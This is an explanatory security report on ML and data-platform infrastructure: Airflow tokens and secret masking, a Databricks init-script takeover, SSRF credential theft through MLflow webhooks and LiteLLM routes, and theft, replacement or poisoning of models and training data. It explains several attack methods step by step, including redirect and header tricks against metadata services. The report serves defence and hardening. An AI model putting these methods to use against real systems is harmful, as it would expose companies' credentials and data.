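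Old versions remain in wide use. Over 30 days up to August 2026, programmers and their build systems downloaded Airflow about 22 million times from PyPI, the public store of Python packages. Version 2 accounted for 55% of the downloads, version 3 for 44% and version 1 for 0.4%, or some 88,000 downloads. Shares of downloads can differ from shares of installations, though Reflectiz treats them as the same. A build job that reinstalls Airflow after every code change can produce hundreds of downloads a month, while a forgotten server set up in 2020 produces none and is more likely to lack a login.

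The downloads show that many teams were still building on unsupported software. The project ended support for version 1.10 on 17 June 2021 and for version 2 on 22 April 2026, according to Apache Airflow's *Supported versions*. But Astronomer, which sells a hosted Airflow, will maintain the last release of version 2 for its paying customers until April 2027.

### What version 3 moved

In Airflow 2, each worker connected directly to the metadata database. It held the database password and the Fernet key, so an intruder who ran one command on a worker could read every stored credential and rewrite the record of any task. Airflow 3, released in April 2025, put the API server between workers and the database. The scheduler now issues a token for each task, and the worker presents it to the API server to fetch a Connection or report progress, so it no longer needs the database password.

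Apache Airflow's *JWT Token Authentication* describes two tokens. A waiting task carries the first, which only allows it to start. When the worker starts the task, the API server replies with a second token that allows everything a running task needs. This token lasts ten minutes by default and renews automatically until the task ends. Nobody can revoke either token early, because the developers chose to rely on short lifetimes instead.

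The change protects the metadata database better than the secrets. A running task's token can read every Connection and Variable on the installation, including those the task never uses. At the payments company, an analyst who put a command in the date field could no longer rewrite the metadata database, but could still get the transaction database's password from the API server. Apache Airflow's security model lists this broad access as a known limitation, not a vulnerability. Its table of settings still includes the Fernet key among those that workers need, although the key is of little use without the metadata database. The change protects that database only if the operator removes its password from the workers' configuration.

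The DAG processor and the triggerer still connect directly to the database. They run DAG authors' code under the same operating-system account as the parent program, which holds the database password. Airflow hides the password from that code to prevent accidents, but a determined author can recover it. The developers plan to route both programs through the API server too.

*Fixing the token authentication revocation scoping and securing the execution boundary*, a contributor's talk at Airflow Summit, lists tokens that nobody could revoke, tasks that lost their authentication while queuing, and processes that inherited the key for signing tokens. The separate token for waiting tasks addresses the queuing problem. Version 3.2.0 began cancelling web users' tokens at logout and stopped Airflow from writing tasks' tokens to the logs, where web users could have used them to act as DAG authors,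 according to the Apache Software Foundation.

The signing secret is now one of the most valuable things in an Airflow installation. In the simpler of Airflow's two signing modes, the same secret creates and checks tokens. Reflectiz warns that an outsider who guessed it could forge a token for a task that never existed and read decrypted credentials without running anything on a worker. The attacker would also need to reach the API server.

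If the operator sets no secret, each Airflow program generates its own random one, and the programs then reject each other's tokens. Operators of larger installations therefore have to choose a secret, and a hurried operator may choose badly. The mismatch may also explain some of the failed upgrades that Sahar collected, in which workers could not authenticate to the new API server and tasks silently stopped. She thinks these failures are why so many users stayed on version 2. The reports confirm that the failures happened, but they don't show how many users stayed on version 2 because of them.

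Apache Airflow supports a safer mode that uses a key pair. The private key, which creates tokens, stays with the scheduler and API server. The public key can only check tokens.

Version 3 still needs a broker if the operator uses Celery, and the queued messages now include the waiting tasks' tokens. According to the developers, the API server answers a request to start a task with one of these tokens by returning the more powerful token. Someone who read the queue and reached the API server before the worker did would apparently receive it, so an open broker may be as dangerous in version 3 as it was in version 2. The developers, however, argue that a stolen queue token is nearly harmless because it can only start a task that is already due to run.

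### Hiding secrets by the name of the field

Airflow replaces secrets with asterisks when it shows Connections, Variables and logs. It identifies secret values in a Connection's Extra field by their names. Apache Airflow's *Masking sensitive data* lists ten sensitive names, including "password", "token", "secret" and "api_key", and operators can add more.

This fails, for example, with a Slack webhook, a web address that accepts messages from other programs. Anyone who knows the address can post to its Slack channel, so it works as a password. Airflow's Slack add-on keeps this address in a field named "webhook_url", which contains none of the ten listed names. Before version 3.2.2, Airflow therefore showed the address in plain text to every user with permission to read Connections, though it hid a field named "password" beside it. Sahar found this in version 3.2.1 and, in a demonstration,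 used a leaked address to post a fake alert under the app's name.

The Apache Software Foundation confirms the flaw (CVE-2026-45192) and the version that fixed it. One edition of Airflow's documentation lists the general behaviour as a limitation, with a warning that Airflow does not automatically hide fields in Extra whose names lack the listed keywords. The developers were still right to treat this case as a vulnerability, because their own add-on used one of the unprotected names.

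A longer list helps only with names that somebody has thought of. Months earlier, the developers had to deal with "access_key" and "connection_string", which Airflow's add-on for a Microsoft messaging service used for credentials. Before that, they had to deal with network proxy addresses that contained passwords.

Airflow can fail to mask a secret even when its name is on the list. Before version 3.3.0, one function for reading many Variables at once passed their values to the masking code without their names. Deeply nested values also went unmasked because the code only checked down to a certain depth. The developers had fixed a shallower form of that problem in version 3.2.0 and had to return to it in 3.2.2. Another flaw exposed the credentials Airflow uses to log in to its secrets manager, a separate system where a company can store its credentials. Apache Airflow's *Release Notes* for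 version 3.3.1, of August 2026, list more fixes for Variables stored as lists, the audit log and settings that belong to a single team.

Airflow would be safer if it hid every field in Extra except those known to be harmless. An unfamiliar field name would then slightly inconvenience an engineer instead of exposing a credential.

### The operator's share of the work

Reflectiz reports that Airflow 3 by default sends traffic between workers and the API server unencrypted. That traffic includes Connections, Variables and tokens, so an eavesdropper on the internal network could read them without guessing the signing secret. Connections to the broker, the log server and the metadata database are also unencrypted unless the operator enables encryption.

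Apache Airflow's security model gives this job to the "deployment manager", the person who installs and runs Airflow. That person must also limit who can reach the web page and watch for unusual activity. The model describes Airflow as "not designed to be exposed to untrusted users on the public internet". Anyscale takes a similar position on Ray, but unlike Ray, Airflow comes with a login.

Sahar thinks it is defensible to leave encryption to operators, because certificates and networks differ so much between a laptop and a locked-down cluster that Airflow cannot determine the right setup. Her complaint is that operators who try to set up encryption run into problems. One user turned it on with a self-made certificate, and the web page worked but the workers' connections failed. Three months later another user reported the same failure and asked for a way to switch off the certificate check.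 One encrypted setting for Redis falls back to an unencrypted connection, with a warning that is easy to miss. Version 3.3.0 fixed part of this. Leaving encryption to operators is fair only if the software's own encryption options work, and for some installations they evidently did not.

The developers accept blame for other unsafe defaults. In July 2026 the Apache Software Foundation published an entry on the add-on that fetches DAG files from a Git repository, which by default did not verify the server's identity. Someone able to intercept the connection could have supplied altered code. Another entry said that, for logins through Microsoft's Azure service, Airflow by default did not check the signature on the user's identity token, so an attacker could have forged a token and logged in as an administrator. New releases of both add-ons turned the checks on. A company can protect unencrypted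 traffic by running it over a private network, but it has no comparable way to make up for Airflow's failure to check a login's signature.

CVE-2025-66236 concerns secrets from Airflow's configuration file appearing in logs. The advisory also acknowledges that before version 3.2.0 it was unclear how much operators had to secure themselves, so they could have made wrong assumptions. The fix included better documentation. In *Docs*, a change dated 6 April, Potiuk (2026) added an explanation of what Airflow does not isolate, including the DAG processor's access to the database. Operators who moved to version 3 in its first year made their security decisions without this explanation.

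## Databricks: when users of one workspace are not kept apart

A large company may give hundreds of employees a login to its data platform, and an attacker who steals one of their passwords gets in too. The platform therefore has to protect its users from each other as well as from outsiders. In 2023, two security researchers showed that in Databricks' default configuration, a user with the fewest possible permissions could take over every cluster in the workspace.

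### Workspaces, clusters and start-up scripts

Databricks is a commercial platform for data processing and machine learning, built on Apache Spark, an open-source engine that spreads work across many machines. Customers work in workspaces, which are shared environments that hold a team's clusters, scheduled jobs and notebooks (documents for writing code and running it piece by piece).

Databricks divides its platform into a control plane and a compute plane (Databricks, 2026). In the control plane, the company runs the web application and manages notebooks, settings and clusters. The compute plane processes the data. Its clusters traditionally run in the customer's own cloud account, but customers can also choose "serverless" computing, which runs in Databricks' account.

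Suppose the payments company uses Databricks to compute the fraud model's inputs. The engineers' cluster holds the password for the transaction database, and the analysts have a smaller cluster for reports. Both groups use one workspace so they can share notebooks and tables. The company expects analysts' code to run only on the analysts' cluster.

But the two clusters also share storage. The Databricks File System (DBFS) makes cloud storage look like a local disk, and in 2023 every user of a workspace could read its files and add new ones.

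Clusters can run init scripts, small programs that start on each machine before Spark does. Teams use them to install software or adjust network settings. A cluster-scoped script runs only on clusters configured to use it. A global script runs across the workspace, and only an administrator can create one. In early 2023, Databricks still supported two older types, legacy global scripts and cluster-named scripts, both stored on DBFS.

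### How an ordinary user took over other clusters

In *Bypassing cluster isolation in Databricks Platform*, a report for the security consultancy SEC Consult, Roth and Bartholdy describe a test on a new Azure workspace. They created an administrator, a user with only the default permissions, and three clusters. The user could run notebooks on the first cluster but could not see the other two, which belonged to the administrator. One of those two had an init script stored on DBFS, and the other had no init script.

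The researchers used the user's notebook to list the files on DBFS and found the administrator's script. They could not overwrite it, but they could rename it and save a new file under the old name. The cluster's settings identified the script only by its name, so the cluster ran the researchers' file at the next restart. The file ran as root, the account with full control of a machine, and gave them remote control of the cluster.

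Their second attack did not need an existing script. Databricks had deprecated legacy global scripts in 2020, advising customers to stop using them, but left the feature on by default, even in new workspaces. The researchers put a script in the fixed folder for these scripts, and every cluster ran it at its next start, including the ordinary user's cluster and the one that had no script of its own.

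The attacks had three causes: every user could write to the shared storage, clusters ran scripts stored there, and a deprecated type of script was still enabled. Fixing either of the first two would have stopped both attacks, but disabling the deprecated script type would have stopped only the second.

Root access also exposed secrets. The researchers had put test secrets in the settings of the administrator's clusters, including some from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing credentials. Even a workspace administrator could not read the Key Vault secrets directly, but a cluster fetches their actual values when it starts, so a user with root access could read them in plain text. At the payments company, an analyst could have obtained the transaction database's password this way.

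The last step was to get an administrator's token. Joosua Santasalo of the security company Secureworks had already found that users could steal each other's tokens on a shared cluster, and Databricks had responded by isolating users, especially administrators, from one another. Root access bypassed that isolation. When the administrator ran a simple notebook on the compromised cluster, the token travelled unencrypted, and the researchers copied it and used it to make a request that only an administrator can make. A real attacker would have had to wait for an administrator to use the cluster, but could then have controlled the whole workspace, including any models stored there.

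### Instructions in a place anyone can write

The underlying fault is that a high-privilege process reads its instructions from a place where low-privilege users can write. Anyone who can write there can use the process's privileges, whatever the permissions on the process itself. An open Airflow message broker has the same fault.

A review of permissions can easily miss this fault. If the payments company had checked the analysts' access to the engineers' cluster, it would have found none, and their access to DBFS would have looked like ordinary file sharing. To find the fault, a reviewer has to list the files that each privileged program loads and check who can change them.

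That check has to cover renaming and deleting as well as editing. DBFS kept the researchers from overwriting the administrator's script, but they could get around this by giving its name to another file. Clusters could have rejected the replacement if their settings had included a hash of the approved script, a short value computed from its contents.

### Which scripts were open to the attack

Databricks and the researchers published their findings together. *Securing Databricks cluster init scripts* (Florio, Roth and Bartholdy) lists the types of init script and where customers could store them.

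| Script type and storage place | Cloud providers | Open to the attack? | Deprecated before the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy global | AWS, Azure | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster-named | AWS, Azure | Yes | Yes |
| Global | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | No | No |
| Cluster-scoped, on DBFS | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | Yes | No |
| Cluster-scoped, in workspace files | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | No | No |
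| Cluster-scoped, in the cloud provider's storage | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | No | No |

According to Databricks, an attacker needed a valid account, and the workspace needed either legacy global scripts switched on or an existing cluster-named or cluster-scoped script on DBFS. The account requirement rules out strangers. A workspace with default settings met the other condition, because legacy global scripts were on and the attacker could supply the file. Roth and Bartholdy add that the attacker had to be able to run notebooks, as users of such a platform normally can.

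Databricks also pointed out that it had deprecated legacy global scripts nearly three years earlier and that customers could turn them off with a single switch. That is a reasonable reply to customers who kept using the feature against advice, but not to those who had never used it and so had no reason to look for the switch. Databricks could have turned the feature off in new workspaces in 2020 without breaking anyone's scripts, but did so only after the researchers' report. The deprecation also didn't cover cluster-scoped scripts on DBFS, which were part of the problem and still supported.

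Florio and colleagues report that Databricks found no evidence of anyone using the attack. They do not say what the company searched, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding. SEC Consult rated the impact as critical, but its report lists no CVE number, so customers who relied on the CVE catalogue for warnings could have missed the problem.

### What Databricks changed

SEC Consult reported the problem on 26 January 2023. Databricks confirmed it on 15 February, proposed a solution on 29 March, and agreed to publication on 2 May. It stopped offering the deprecated types in new workspaces, gave existing customers tools for moving their scripts, and set 1 September 2023 as the end-of-life date for both types.

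Databricks added workspace files as a new place to store cluster-scoped scripts and made it the default. Owners can set permissions there for each file or folder, which they cannot do on DBFS.

Databricks may have postponed the September deadline. The support article *DBFS init script detection notebook* (Pavlacka, 2024) gives 1 December 2023 as the end-of-life date for all scripts on DBFS, including both deprecated types.

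Databricks' current documentation is not entirely consistent about whether init scripts on DBFS can still be used. According to Databricks' *What are init scripts?*, these scripts no longer work, and customers have to move them before they can start their clusters. The same page says that deprecated types of init script might still be present in workspaces created before 21 February 2023. Databricks' *Cluster-scoped init scripts* adds that some workspaces still offer DBFS as a storage location to support old workloads. Administrators of older workspaces should therefore check for such scripts. The notebook that Pavlacka describes finds them across clusters, jobs and other settings.

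DBFS is still in use and, by default, still open to everyone in the workspace. Databricks does not consider this "necessarily a major data exfiltration concern", because customers can limit which networks people can reach it from. But those limits do little against insiders, who are already on an allowed network. Databricks does advise customers not to keep production data on DBFS.

Administrators can also switch off the shared storage areas in Databricks. Databricks warns that the change can take 20 minutes to spread and that running clusters keep their access until someone restarts them. Jobs that still use those areas then fail, and customers can no longer use the areas for cluster libraries, log delivery or an older form of the MLflow registry, so companies with many old jobs may put off the change. Libraries are also code that a cluster loads, so a cluster that still takes them from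 storage that every user can change has much the same weakness as the old scripts.

New customers start with safer settings. Accounts created after 19 December 2025 do not have DBFS's shared areas by default, according to Databricks' *Disable access to legacy features in new workspaces*, though a workspace administrator can turn them back on. Databricks' *Migrate your account to UC-only workspaces* announced the same default for new workspaces in all accounts from 30 September 2026. The change does not affect existing workspaces, so the risk is greatest in the oldest ones.

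### Separating users on a shared cluster

Databricks clusters have three main access modes. In standard mode, many people share a cluster, and Databricks says that a set of technologies called Lakeguard isolates each user's code from other users and from the Spark engine. Dedicated mode assigns a cluster to one user or group. An older mode, "no isolation shared", runs everyone's code in the same environment. If an administrator runs something there, other users' code can access the administrator's token, according to Databricks' *Enable admin protection for no isolation shared clusters in your account*.

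Databricks recommends the first two modes or serverless computing. Customers who must keep the third should turn on a setting that protects administrators' credentials. Databricks' *Enforce user isolation cluster types on a workspace* describes a stricter setting that prevents anyone from creating or starting a no-isolation cluster. Clusters already running continue until their next restart.

In 2023, isolating users on a cluster did not stop the attack, because the attacker's init script ran as root when the cluster started. Roth and Bartholdy found that their attack affected every type of cluster. Standard mode now accepts an init script only if an administrator has put it on an approved list. This protects the cluster as long as nobody else can replace the approved file. For clusters in standard or dedicated mode, Databricks recommends keeping init scripts in volumes, which are storage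 areas governed by Unity Catalog, its permission system. Serverless computing does not support init scripts, so attackers cannot use this method there.

Administrators can also limit who creates clusters and use compute policies to control a cluster's size, software version and Spark settings. Databricks recommends these policies for managing init scripts too. The payments company could let analysts use an existing cluster without letting them create one with weaker isolation.

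The default permissions are also changing. The ordinary user in SEC Consult's test had two permissions, "Workspace access" and "Databricks SQL access", which new users inherited automatically. From 14 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's coming?*, administrators in every Azure Databricks workspace must grant them explicitly. Existing users keep the permissions they have, so a company still has to review old accounts.

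### Service accounts and tokens

Databricks recommends running production jobs under service principals, which are accounts for programs instead of people. If the nightly job runs under an engineer's own account, it may fail when the engineer leaves. With a service principal, the company can also give the job access to the transaction data without giving the engineer the same access.

Service principals do not protect against a dishonest administrator or an administrator's stolen token. By default, workspace administrators can create tokens for any service principal in their workspace and change the account a job runs under. Databricks recommends a setting that restricts both powers. On Azure, anyone with Contributor rights or higher over the workspace's resource group automatically becomes a workspace administrator at login, so a company that reviews only the administrators listed in Databricks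 could overlook these people.

Personal access tokens let a user's programs log in to Databricks without a password. Azure can require a second login factor or a trusted network when a person signs in, but it does not apply those checks to these tokens. A thief could therefore use a copied token from outside the trusted network unless the company also restricts which network addresses can connect to Databricks. Where possible, Databricks recommends OAuth, a login system in which a program's access token lasts one hour. Where a company still needs personal tokens, the Azure guide recommends a maximum lifetime of less than 90 days and limits on what each token can do. On Azure, Databricks automatically revokes personal tokens unused for 90 days.

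Databricks (2026) warns in its guide for AWS that removing an employee's permission to use tokens does not cancel their existing tokens. An administrator has to revoke each one when the employee leaves.

Secrets stored in Azure Key Vault also need access permissions set inside Databricks. Databricks fetches them with the same service identity for every user of a workspace, so the vault cannot give an analyst less access than an engineer. Databricks' Security Analysis Tool can check many of these settings automatically.

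All these controls operate within one workspace. Databricks says the strongest isolation it offers is to move sensitive work to a separate workspace, and it also recommends a separate network for such work. The payments company could give its analysts their own workspace with read-only access to the tables they need. It would have to manage two workspaces, but a script that an analyst changed in one would not run on the engineers' clusters in the other.

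## From a compromised tool to the cloud account

Giving the analysts their own workspace does little good if the machines in both workspaces share a workload identity, because an intruder on either set of machines can then use the same rights in the cloud account. The intruder may not even need to run a program on a machine, since a tool that fetches a web address chosen by an outsider can expose the machine's credentials.

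### How a cloud machine gets its credentials

A training machine needs a credential to read files from cloud storage. An engineer could save a permanent key on the machine, but anyone who copied the key could use it until somebody revoked it. Cloud providers therefore run a metadata service at an internal address that is accessible from the machine but not from the internet. The operator attaches an identity to the machine, and programs running there request a temporary credential for that identity from the metadata service. The credential expires within hours, and the program then requests another.

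The original version of Amazon's metadata service requires no password and answers any request from the machine, whichever program sent it. This is a problem because many tools send requests on behalf of their users. For example, a model registry may notify a chat channel about a new model, and a gateway forwards prompts to model providers. If users can choose the address and the tool does not check it properly, an attacker can enter the address of the metadata service. The tool then fetches the credential and, if it displays the reply, reveals it to the attacker.

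This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A firewall that blocks incoming traffic to the metadata service does not stop it, because the request comes from the machine itself. The attacker can normally use the stolen credential from any computer until it expires, and can then repeat the attack to get a new one.

Amazon's more secure version, IMDSv2, makes SSRF harder. A program must first get a session token by sending a type of request that ordinary web fetches do not use, then include the token in a header, a labelled line of information sent with each request. An attacker who controls only the address cannot do either step. IMDSv2 protects a machine only if the operator has switched off version 1, which otherwise still accepts requests without a token.

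### The webhook flaw in MLflow

MLflow can send a message, called a webhook, to a web address when something changes in the model registry. The payments company might use one to tell its fraud team that the night's training has produced a new model version. A test function immediately sends a sample message and shows the reply, so users can check whether the address works.

Early versions of MLflow did not check the address, according to *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. In version 3.10.0, released in February 2026, the developers added a check that looked up the address and rejected it if it belonged to an internal network.

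MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, describes two gaps in the check. MLflow checked only the address the user had entered, but then followed redirects, which are replies from a website that send the visitor to another address. An attacker could enter the address of a harmless-looking public site and have that site redirect MLflow to the metadata service. MLflow also looked up the site's name again when it connected, so an attacker who controlled the name could change the address it pointed to between the two lookups. As with Databricks' start-up scripts, the program could end up using something other than what it had approved.

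Version 3.15.0 closes both gaps. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, MLflow now checks the address of the machine it has actually connected to, before it sends anything, and repeats the check after every redirect.

A researcher reported the flaw on 12 June 2026, and another found it independently two weeks later. MLflow fixed it in version 3.15.0, released on 31 July under a title about three new features. The flaw became public on 2 August and got its CVE entry on 17 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). Attacks began within hours of the entry, so teams that waited for a CVE alert had almost no time to update, even though the new version had been available for more than two weeks.

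CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, according to CISA's addition to the CVE record and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). US federal agencies had until 2 September to fix the flaw.

The evidence of attacks comes mainly from the security company watchTowr, which runs decoy servers around the world. In SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, watchTowr warns that attackers are taking credentials from metadata services. In Cyber Daily, watchTowr specialist Yordan Ganchev describes only attempts to extract them. Activity on decoys is good evidence that attackers tried to steal credentials, but it cannot show how many companies lost them, and neither article names a victim.

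### What the operator's settings changed

CVE-2026-64849 is a flaw in MLflow's code, and upgrading MLflow is the lasting fix. The operator's settings determined whether strangers could reach the flaw and how much they could do with the stolen identity.

By default, an MLflow server lets anyone who can connect to it use the webhook functions without logging in, as SecurityWeek reports from the project's advisory. The CVE record originally called the vulnerable function "unauthenticated" and listed every version before 3.15.0. By late November, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the record had been narrowed to versions from 3.3.0 onwards. It also said that an attacker needs valid credentials if the operator has turned on MLflow's login, because the flaw "does not itself bypass authentication", as Rapid7 (2026) also notes. The severity score is still 9.3 out of 10, which is based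 on an attacker with no account, so it is fair for a server with default settings but too high for one that requires a login.

But a login would not have kept strangers out of every vulnerable MLflow server. CrowdSec, a company that collects attack data from a network of users, has tracked a separate flaw, CVE-2026-2652, that left parts of MLflow's programming interface without a login check. Attacks on it started on 20 July 2026 and came from 129 internet addresses. The developers also patched a flaw involving default credentials in the same period. Operators therefore need to install updates as well as require a login.

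Requiring IMDSv2 should also have protected the credentials of MLflow servers on Amazon's cloud. A redirected request does not carry the session token that IMDSv2 requires, and a redirect cannot make MLflow request one. But the attacker could still have used MLflow to reach other services on the company's internal network, including some management interfaces that accept changes.

### LiteLLM's pass-through routes

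An attacker can get the same kind of credentials through a LiteLLM feature that the project does not consider a flaw. LiteLLM lets administrators create a pass-through route that forwards requests to any address they choose, and it does not check whether the address is internal. Shriki describes tests by Wiz in which a route to the metadata service returned the credentials of the machine running LiteLLM.

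IMDSv2 did not stop this because it is designed to stop attackers who control a request's address but not its headers. A documented LiteLLM feature lets callers choose headers to forward to the target. Wiz used it to supply the headers IMDSv2 requires, as The Hacker News explains. The metadata service then could not distinguish Wiz's requests from those of a legitimate program on the machine.

The pass-through route has no CVE entry and no fix. LiteLLM's security model treats administrators as trusted, and Wiz accepts that the feature is arguably working as intended. But a gateway's administrator may have no rights in the cloud account. At the payments company, a data scientist might manage the gateway's model keys without permission to open the storage holding customers' transactions. A pass-through route would give that data scientist whatever access the gateway's machine has. LiteLLM could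 block the metadata service by default, since hardly anyone has a good reason to send prompts there. It could not simply block all internal addresses, because some companies run models on their own servers.

Administrator access is also easier to get than it sounds. Anyone can get it on a gateway that still accepts the example key. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user with default permissions become an administrator and run code on the server. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that users should patch immediately.

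As of September 2026, The Hacker News knew of no real attack through a pass-through route, but attackers have tried to reach the metadata service through LiteLLM's ordinary chat function. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* records 16 such requests. These requests could succeed only on a gateway that had no master key or used the example key.

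### What attackers took from real systems

In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe three break-ins that Microsoft (2026) investigated. The attackers wanted credentials and, in two of the cases, computing power for mining cryptocurrency. None of the three descriptions mentions theft from a metadata service, but the attackers found plenty of credentials in the tools themselves.

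The first victim ran a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws, one that could let them bypass the login and another that let logged-in users run commands. Their program read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These can include the master key, model providers' API keys, and the address and password of the gateway's database. The attackers then used the database password to copy LiteLLM's tables of models and virtual keys, the keys a gateway issues to its own users.

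The attackers also prepared the machine for mining and removed other attackers' miners from its scheduled jobs. To keep their access, they added their own login key to a service account and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. Replacing the stolen API keys alone would therefore not have locked them out.

The second case involved Kestra, an orchestrator like Airflow. The attackers probably used a flaw that let them skip the login, and then created a workflow that ran their commands. The operator had given Kestra's container access to the Docker socket, which controls the software that runs containers, so the attackers could also read the environment variables of the other containers on the machine, including any cloud keys and database passwords. They then ran a cryptocurrency miner.

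RAGFlow, the third tool, answers questions using a company's documents. Several days before the break-in, someone made its server fetch an outside address, apparently to test whether SSRF would work. The attackers later changed RAGFlow's start-up code to send them every model provider API key that users entered. An operator who replaced a stolen key in RAGFlow would have given them the new one too. Microsoft found no mining and could not determine which flaw let the attackers run code.

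The three cases show that protecting the metadata service leaves other credentials exposed, though they are too few to show how common such attacks are. Microsoft recommends moving provider keys from environment variables to a managed secret store. This would keep the keys from an intruder who can only read the variables, but one who can run commands on the gateway could still request them from the store, because the gateway's own identity needs permission to fetch them.

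In a June 2026 case reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), the security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on an Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", whose identity had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The mining was ordinary, but an intruder on that machine might also have used AI models at the owner's expense.

### One retraining job under two identities

Suppose an attacker steals the temporary credential of the payments company's nightly training job. The company might have limited the job's identity to one storage bucket, which holds a copy of the transactions and the finished models. Or an engineer trying to get past a permission error might have given that identity administrator rights over the whole cloud account and never removed them.

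| What the intruder can do | Identity limited to its own bucket | Identity with account-wide rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' transactions | Yes, the copy in the bucket | Yes, along with other stored data and backups |
| Change training data and models | Yes, those in the bucket | Yes, for every model in the account |
| Read passwords in the secret store | No | Yes |
| Start machines for mining | No | Yes |
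| Use the account's hosted AI models | No | Yes |
| Create a permanent login | No | Yes |
| Switch off activity logs | No | Yes |
| Enter other accounts | No | Yes, where those accounts trust this one |

The stolen credential expires within hours, so an attacker with narrow permissions has to return for a new one and loses access once the company fixes the flaw. Account-wide rights let the attacker create a user with a permanent login in the first few minutes, and upgrading MLflow afterwards does not remove that user. Mage AI's default service account created a similar risk inside a Kubernetes cluster.

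Trust between cloud accounts can let an attacker move from one company's account into its customers' accounts. Customers of Qubole, a data platform, had created roles in their own Amazon accounts that Qubole's account could use. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that an attacker used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to take on those roles between 14 and 26 October 2026. In several customers' accounts, the attacker listed resources, collected secrets, read stored data and tested other credentials found there. The customers could not secure Qubole's credentials, but they decided what each role could do.

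Even the narrow identity in the table gives an intruder access to the bucket, which holds the company's most sensitive data. The company could restrict it further by preventing the job from changing transactions or replacing existing model files. An intruder could still copy the card data and add a malicious model, but could no longer alter the transactions used to train the next model.

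## What an attacker can do to models and training data

An intruder who reaches the payments company's storage bucket can delete files or demand a ransom, as at any other business. Because the bucket also holds a trained model and its training data, the intruder can do other kinds of harm too. Each kind of harm requires a particular permission and leaves a different trace.

| What the intruder does | Permission needed | Where to look for traces |
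|---|---|---|
| Copies a model | Read access to the model files, usually with read access to the registry to find them | Download records in the registry or storage |
| Copies the training data | Read access to the dataset | Download records, mixed in with the training job's own reads |
| Alters the training data | Write access to the dataset or to a system that feeds it | Change records, or differences from an older copy |
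| Replaces a registered model | Write access to the model files | Upload records, or a changed file hash |
| Hides code in a model file | Write access to the model files, or an account on a public site from which the victim downloads models | Code inside the file, or unexpected programs and connections on the machine that loads it |

### How far a stolen login goes

X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their systems as a real intruder would, has published two studies of such attacks. In the first, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (January 2025), Hawkins and Thompson targeted three commercial platforms for building and running models: Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML), BigML and Google's Vertex AI. They assumed that the attacker already had a valid login, key or token, and gave an example for each platform of how the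 attacker might have got it.

On Azure ML, the attacker tricked a data scientist into approving a sign-in that the attacker had started on another device, then used the resulting access token to download models. For BigML, the attacker found a key in a public code repository and used it to copy private datasets. BigML's keys never expire, so one that an employee published by accident years ago may still work.

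The attack in the Vertex AI example took more steps. A phishing message put a remote-control program on an employee's computer. The attacker gained higher privileges on the company's network, moved to a machine-learning engineer's workstation and copied the engineer's Google Cloud tokens. Vertex AI then exported its models to a storage location that the engineer could open, and the attacker downloaded them from there.

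*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of research on attacks and defences, cites this work as showing that the three platforms are vulnerable. The word "vulnerable" could mislead, because the attacks did not need a flaw in the platforms, which carried out ordinary requests from an account with permission to make them. The cited study does not measure how often attackers obtain such accounts, but it shows that an attacker who has one may need nothing else to take the models.

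A card thief with a stolen fraud model could run it on a private computer and adjust a payment until the model accepted it, without the payments company seeing any of the attempts. Academic researchers had earlier shown that outsiders could extract a BigML model by sending it queries and studying the answers. An attacker with a stolen key can skip that work and take the model itself.

Training data can be worth more than the model. It may include personal or medical records, and Hawkins and Thompson point out that the data used to train a coding assistant may contain passwords.

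### Replacing a model without touching the registry

IBM's second study covered MLflow, Azure ML and SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes seven scenarios that the team carried out in simulated attacks for clients. These are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because they worked on real companies' systems, although Hawkins doesn't say how many clients there were or how often the attacks failed.

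These scenarios also began with stolen credentials. In one, a data scientist's notebook on Azure ML contained the user name and password for MLflow in plain text, which was enough for the attacker to log in and download models. In another, the attacker found a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and altered a project file. The company's automation fetched the new version and ran it on a SageMaker machine, where the attacker could look for more credentials. In a third, the attacker used administrator rights over SageMaker to attach a start-up script to a notebook's machine, which ran it as root at the next restart, much as the Databricks clusters had run the researchers' scripts.

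A registry entry usually points to model files in separate storage. In the SageMaker scenario, an attacker needed read-only access to both SageMaker and the storage to copy a model. Replacing the model required write access to the storage, but still only read access to SageMaker.

The attacker could therefore change the file behind a registry entry without editing the entry itself. At the payments company, an engineer who checked the registry would still see the approved version number and test scores, but the scores would belong to the replaced file. A review of who can edit the registry would not reveal the problem either. Hawkins recommends checking the integrity of model files. A deployment system could do this by comparing each file's hash with one recorded at approval, or by verifying a signature.

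Hawkins lists Amazon's ready-made policies, which cover all the storage in an account, as the minimum permissions for the attack. A custom policy limited to the bucket with the models would presumably be enough. The payments company's nightly training job has that access even under its narrow identity.

In the study's two replacement scenarios, on SageMaker and Azure ML, the new file contained code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. The simplest version discarded the working model, so a fraud system would have stopped scoring payments and someone would soon have noticed. Hawkins mentions that an attacker could instead add the code to the existing model. None of the seven scenarios changed a model's decisions while leaving it otherwise normal. An attacker with the same write access could do that, but the change would have to pass the company's tests or be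 made after the tests had run.

### Changing what the model learns

Hawkins and Thompson also covered data poisoning, which doesn't require changing the model files. A fraudster with write access to the transactions table could relabel past frauds at one merchant as legitimate payments. The payments company's own pipeline would then train a model on the false labels, evaluate it and deploy it that night.

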